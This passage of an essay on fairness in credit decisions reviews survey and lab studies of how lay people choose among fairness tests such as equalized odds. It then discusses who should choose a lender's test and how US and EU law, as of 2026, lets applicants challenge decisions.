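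This makes it possible to look for the first assumption behind equalized odds in a person's answers. Anyone who holds it should give weight only to repayment.

Yaghini and colleagues tried the method on 90 crowd workers, using criminal defendants instead of borrowers. Each worker answered 55 questions: 5 on which characteristics may affect a decision, 25 on which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and 25 on which of two would benefit more from the decision. The average weights for desert are below, where a negative number means less deserving of leniency.

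| Characteristic of the defendant | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
| Each earlier conviction | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Not white | +0.11 |

The outcome mattered a great deal, but the charge mattered slightly more, and equalized odds leaves the charge out. Some workers also objected that nobody knows who will reoffend when the decision is made, which is the same point Long and Hinsch make about risk.

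When asked directly, most workers said that race and gender should not affect the decision, but when judging cases, the workers on average treated women and non-white defendants as more deserving of leniency. They may have been correcting for unfair treatment elsewhere, or they may not have noticed the inconsistency. Either way, a fairness test based on people's stated principles can differ from one based on their judgments of cases.

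Yaghini and colleagues assume that desert is a linear function of a person's attributes, so their model can't represent a worker who thinks a felony matters only for repeat offenders. Judgments of desert could easily be different in lending, because a defendant who reoffends has done something wrong and a borrower who defaults may not have.

### Dividing money between two applicants

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people online how a loan officer should divide a sum of money between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally or split it in proportion to the rates. People tended to find the proportional split fairest. If $50,000 were split that way between the nurse with a 95% chance of repaying and the taxi driver with a 60% chance, she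 would get about $30,600 and he would get about $19,400.

This is close to Broome's principle, with the repayment rate as the strength of the claim. It differs greatly from what lenders do, because a single cutoff gives the nurse everything and the driver nothing. It also differs somewhat from equalized odds, since the participants compared risks without being told who would repay. But people who can divide a sum may do so simply because they can, so the result is weaker evidence of what they would accept when the lender must answer yes or no.

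### What changed when people had to state their reasons

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) ran the most direct trial of the four-question procedure, in a laboratory at the University of Zurich. The 109 participants, science and engineering students with an average age of 23, played an employment agency that gives out places in a job-coaching program based on a model's predictions of who will find work afterwards. They saw how often the model was right and wrong about black and white job seekers, and chose one of four fairness tests.

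The 54 students in the control group chose a test straight away. The other 55 answered two questions, and their two answers together determined the test. The first question was who benefits: everybody who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find work, or only those the model is right about. The second was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find work, with the suggestion that money spent on the rest might be wasted.

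The published figures imply these choices:

| Test | Control group | Students who answered the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 |
| Equality of opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Equal share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work | 4 | 10 |

The two columns differ by more than chance would explain, so making people state utilities and claims did change the test they ended up with. It is less clear that this brought out their real convictions. The two questions allowed six combinations of answers, three of which led to equality of opportunity. If students had answered at random, 27 or 28 would have landed in that row, close to the actual 31.

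Kandul and colleagues put more emphasis on the last row, which best fits the view that only a job makes the coaching worthwhile, and they report the rise there as significant. But an ordinary comparison of 4 out of 54 with 10 out of 55 gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The question that matters most for equalized odds is whether claims can depend on the outcome. Thirty-one of the 55 students let them and 24 did not, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.77 in the study's test). This nearly even split could mean that half the students firmly held each view, or that most had no view. Equalized odds was not among the options they were given.

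Students in both groups rated the agency's decisions about equally fair. The ratings followed the size of the gap between black and white job seekers, whichever test the students had picked. A person might therefore accept the argument for a test, see the lender pass it and still think the result looks unfair.

### Eighteen people and a credit model

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 adults who had no background in AI but who might be assessed with a credit model. Each participant had an hour with a program that explained eight fairness tests through charts and individual cases. The program used a model trained on 1,000 German credit records, and participants could check the model for bias by age, gender and status as a foreign worker.

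One person ranked equalized odds first, another ranked equality of opportunity first, and nobody ranked statistical parity first. Nine of the 18 ranked equalized odds in their top three, including one who would use it only if good and bad credit ratings were equally common.

Seven people preferred conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as their job, savings or credit history. Among tests that look at individuals, six people chose counterfactual fairness (the decision would be the same if the applicant's age or gender were different) and five chose consistency (similar applicants get similar decisions). Two people ranked those two tests equal first, so the first choices add up to more than 18.

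The most popular answer was that people with the same jobs, savings or records have equal claims, whether or not they go on to repay. This is closer to Hinsch's view than to Ruth's. But one participant pointed out that employment and credit history themselves depend on age. Comparing only people with equally long records would hide the disadvantage of being young.

The participants then met in three teams to agree on a test.

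| Team | How it decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness for anyone who complains |
| 2 | Unanimity, which led to deadlock | Conditional statistical parity, then both individual tests |
| 3 | Debate, with some members dominating | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

Each of the three teams reached agreement by combining tests, but Team 3 puts them in the reverse of Team 1's order, and when two tests conflict the order determines who gets the loan. Team 1 also proposed a second look for anyone who complains, a good idea that rarely appears in the statistical literature.

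The study is small, and eight participants found the program mentally taxing, so it is weak evidence that the public rejects equalized odds. The criterion may have been unpopular partly because a test that compares people by something the lender cannot yet know is hard to explain in an hour.

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, had 26 lay people act as auditors in a credit case, choosing which characteristics to check, matching each with a test and setting the largest acceptable gap. They looked at many characteristics that discrimination law does not protect, used different tests for different purposes and set stricter limits on gaps than experts usually do. Some wanted to design their own tests. If an applicant may reasonably want one test for gender and another for savings, a lender that announces it "meets equalized odds" answers only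 part of what people ask.

### Moral values and views of debt

Knowing more about credit may not bring people's views on lending closer together. In *Attitudes to Debt*, Paine, Schoar and Thesmar (2025) asked people to decide hypothetical cases about debt contracts and measured their moral values separately with a standard questionnaire. Participants with more conservative values were more in favor of pricing loans by credit score, of strict collateral and of tough bankruptcy rules. More liberal participants put more weight on insuring people against bad luck. Financial literacy did not weaken the link between people's values and their beliefs about what is economically efficient.

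But when the researchers randomly varied the costs and benefits of debt in the cases, participants changed their answers in the direction economic theory predicts. So evidence about defaults and interest rates should change Ruth's and Idris's views somewhat, though they may well still disagree.

### Who should answer

The lender has the records and bears the cost, and at present it usually chooses the test. It also has an interest in the result. The two-group lender passes equalized odds but fails statistical parity and predictive parity, so if it may choose its own test, it could easily pick one that it passes.

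Even well-intentioned efforts to define fairness can leave borrowers without a direct say. Kiva, an American nonprofit, lets individuals fund small loans to borrowers around the world and recommends particular loans to them. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), nine Kiva employees took part in workshops on how to measure whether those recommendations are just. The researchers chose employees because employees will make the decisions. The employees tended to favor the concerns of the outside group they worked with most, whether borrowers, lenders or local partner organizations. No borrower took part, so borrowers' interests depended on which employees spoke for them.

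A regulator could set the same answers for every lender, which would stop lenders from shopping for tests. But the regulator would have to guess what loans are worth to people, and a wrong guess can hurt the group that the rule is meant to help, as the example from Ben-Porat and colleagues showed. The regulator's answers can also change with the government, as they did for American lenders in 2026.

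Applicants know things that neither of the others does, above all how a refusal harmed them, so they are the best witnesses on the first question. On the third, they have a stake in the answer, as the lender does, and the people with the most at stake are often those who never applied because they expected a refusal.

The remaining option is to put the assumptions to a vote. Yaghini and colleagues' method could easily produce one, but they argue against relying on a simple majority, because a majority should not decide the rights of a minority. They want affected people, experts and policymakers to deliberate together, perhaps giving extra weight to people whom earlier decisions excluded, and they want some way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights.

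Their data show that the average weights can depend on who is on the panel. White participants gave reoffending an average weight of −0.45 and non-white participants −0.29. Because 73% of the panel was white, the overall average was −0.41, whereas a panel with equal numbers would have given −0.37. Only about 24 participants were not white, so the gap between the groups is uncertain. The method of combining answers also mattered, as a statistical model designed to find common ground gave earlier convictions much more weight than simple averaging did.

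Voting on the four questions one at a time has another defect. Suppose three people agree on which groups to compare and vote on the remaining questions.

| | Value of a loan | Equal claims | Pattern | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | The same for everyone | All applicants | A minimum for each group | Every group's approval rate reaches a minimum |
| Voter 2 | The same for everyone | Would-be repayers only | Equality | Equality of opportunity |
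| Voter 3 | Only repaid loans count | All applicants | Equality | Equal share of applicants who get a loan and repay it |
| Majority | The same for everyone | All applicants | Equality | Statistical parity |

Each majority is two to one, and together they produce a test that none of the three wanted. Voting on whole tests avoids this but doesn't require anyone to give reasons.

These questions could sensibly go to different people. Applicants' testimony and repayment records should inform the first. Discrimination law already answers much of the second, though combinations of traits need attention. The third and fourth are moral questions about a service that people need. A public body that has to publish its reasons and answer objections is better placed than a bank to settle them. The lender should do the measuring and show its figures. This arrangement would make the politics of the choice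 visible, though it would not remove them.

### Unstable answers and unjust agreements

One objection to asking people at all is that their answers depend on how one asks. Two extra questions led the Zurich students to different tests, and the set of options behind those questions favoured one result. Kandul and colleagues call perceptions of fairness malleable and warn that someone could use guidance of this kind to manipulate people.

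People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, however. A student who drops equal accuracy after thinking about who benefits from coaching may have learned something. Changes are worrying when they depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. An organizer can check for this by presenting the options differently to different panels. If the answers vary widely, the panels have given no mandate, and the lender should not claim one. Some groups are also more stable than others. In Team 2 of the credit study, all six members heard each other's reasons and kept their original choices.

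People may also overestimate how many others agree with them. In the Zurich experiment, more than 60% of students expected their own choice to be the most common one. A lender's staff are probably prone to the same mistake, which is a reason to ask outsiders even when the staff all agree.

The deeper objection is that agreement doesn't make a choice just. Kumar and colleagues recount testimony to Congress about American mortgage lenders who, before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, required single women to find a male co-signer. A panel of bankers at the time might have approved this requirement with little argument, but it would still have wronged the women.

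This objection is correct, so answering the four questions can't certify a test as fair. It can make an assumption such as "would-be defaulters have no claim to a loan" explicit, so that someone who thinks it false can challenge it. That gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on the panel being right. The co-signer rule fell after people had to defend it in public.

### What the law lets people challenge

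As of December 2026, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, give refused applicants a right to know why. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

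The taxi driver would learn that his bankruptcy counted against him, and he could correct the record if it were wrong. He would not learn how often the lender refuses people like him who would have repaid. The duty covers the factors in his own file, not the choice of fairness test.

He could hardly make the comparison himself. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. It makes an exception for voluntary self-testing, but Kumar and colleagues found that lenders rarely use it. Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and sex, and outsiders can use these public data to compare approval rates between groups. The data don't show who would have repaid, so outsiders can check statistical parity but not equalized odds.

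Disparate impact came closer to addressing who has an equal claim to a loan. In the traditional procedure, a plaintiff first shows that a specific policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the lender refused to use. At the first step, an expert witness had to choose which applicants to compare, and the courts' preference for comparing qualified applicants implicitly answered the question of who has an equal claim. But as of 2022, according to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had used the doctrine to overturn the use of credit scoring.

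According to KPMG's (2026) summary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau justified dropping the doctrine in its 2026 rule by arguing that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. That is some reason to doubt that public consultation will settle the third question.

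The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The CFPB's new rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, which widen access to credit for historically underserved people. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes the for-profit versions as practically eliminated. A lender that gives the fourth answer, to do the most for the worst-off group, has therefore lost one of the clearest legal ways to act on it.

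On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule in the federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, but it has recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages.

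If the plaintiffs win, they will restore a way to challenge unequal effects, but expert witnesses and judges will still choose the fairness test case by case. The half of equalized odds that compares applicants who would default has no obvious role in the doctrine.

European law gives applicants more ways to challenge a decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious consequences can usually demand human intervention, present her case and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court added that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

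The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, express her view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The directive also requires lenders to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. That partly answers the third question and, like Hinsch's answer, relies on predicted risk rather than actual repayment.

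All these rights belong to an individual applicant disputing a single decision. A reviewer could look again at an immigrant's rent payments and approve her. That would help her, but the reviewer would not have to ask whether the lender refuses a larger share of good borrowers in her group than in others.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice of test. From 2 December 2027, when its duties for credit scoring begin to apply, the provider of a scoring system must keep technical documentation that includes the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act does not prescribe a metric or require the provider to defend the view of who has a claim to a loan that its chosen metric assumes. The documentation is for the authorities, and applicants have no general right to see it.
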